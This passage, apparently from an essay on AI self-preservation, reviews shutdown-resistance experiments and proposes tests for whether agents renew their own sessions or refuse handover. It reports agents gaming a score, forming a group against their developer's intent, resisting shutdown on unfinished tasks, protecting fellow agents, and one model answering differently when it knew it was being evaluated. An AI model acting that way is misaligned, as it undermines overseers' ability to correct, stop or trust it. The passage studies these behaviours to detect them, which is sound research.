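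Like Ridgway's employment interviewers, the agents satisfied a measure at the expense of the work it was meant to measure, but they went much further. Their goal was a better score, which they could pursue without any wish to survive. Their motive is also harder to establish than their conduct. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, so the reasons the agents gave in writing are imperfect evidence of their motives. The incident does show that agents can form a working group when their developer intends them to stay apart.

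### After the task is finished

Nearly all of these experiments interrupt unfinished work or ask a model to make a decision about a replacement. Rajamanoharan and Nanda instead sent the shutdown notice only after the model had submitted its answers, and they kept the original, unclarified instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of theirs. This is the best evidence that the unfinished task caused the earlier resistance.

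This experiment still doesn't reproduce the situation that the polio foundation faced in 1955. The model had just submitted its answers, so it had no reason to doubt that it was finished, and the user asked it to stop. O'Connor received no such request. Bostrom's paperclip agent doesn't either, and it carries on because it cannot be certain that it has succeeded. None of the experiments described here tests whether an agent that has reached its goal stops without being told to.

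A test could give an agent several days' work, such as moving a firm's records to a new database, and a written definition of when the work is complete. The agent would keep notes between sessions and could renew its own session at a small cost. Nobody would tell it to stop. Researchers would record how soon it reported finishing, how often it rechecked the records, whether it found itself new work, and whether it kept renewing.

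Extra work alone would not show that the agent was trying to survive, since it might only be careful. So in a second version, the session would end at a fixed hour whatever the agent did. If the agent still rechecked the records just as often, it would not be doing so to stay in operation. In a third version, another system with the same instructions would offer to take over any remaining checks. An agent that stayed on only to check the records should accept, while one that had acquired survival as a goal should find reasons to refuse. To test for imitation, the researchers could describe the end of the session to some agents as a routine expiry and to others as the end of their existence.

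Researchers would also need to ask some agents whether to renew a different agent's session. Song's results suggest that a model may protect any fellow agent, so an agent that renewed its own session no more readily than another's would not be favouring itself. The work would have to look ordinary, because at least one model gave different answers when it knew it was being evaluated. Detecting rare behaviour would take thousands of runs.

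The same test could then use a team of agents that can assign work to one another. If agents working alone stopped when the records were complete, but agents in a team kept answering one another's requests, the team's continued activity would be by-product survival.
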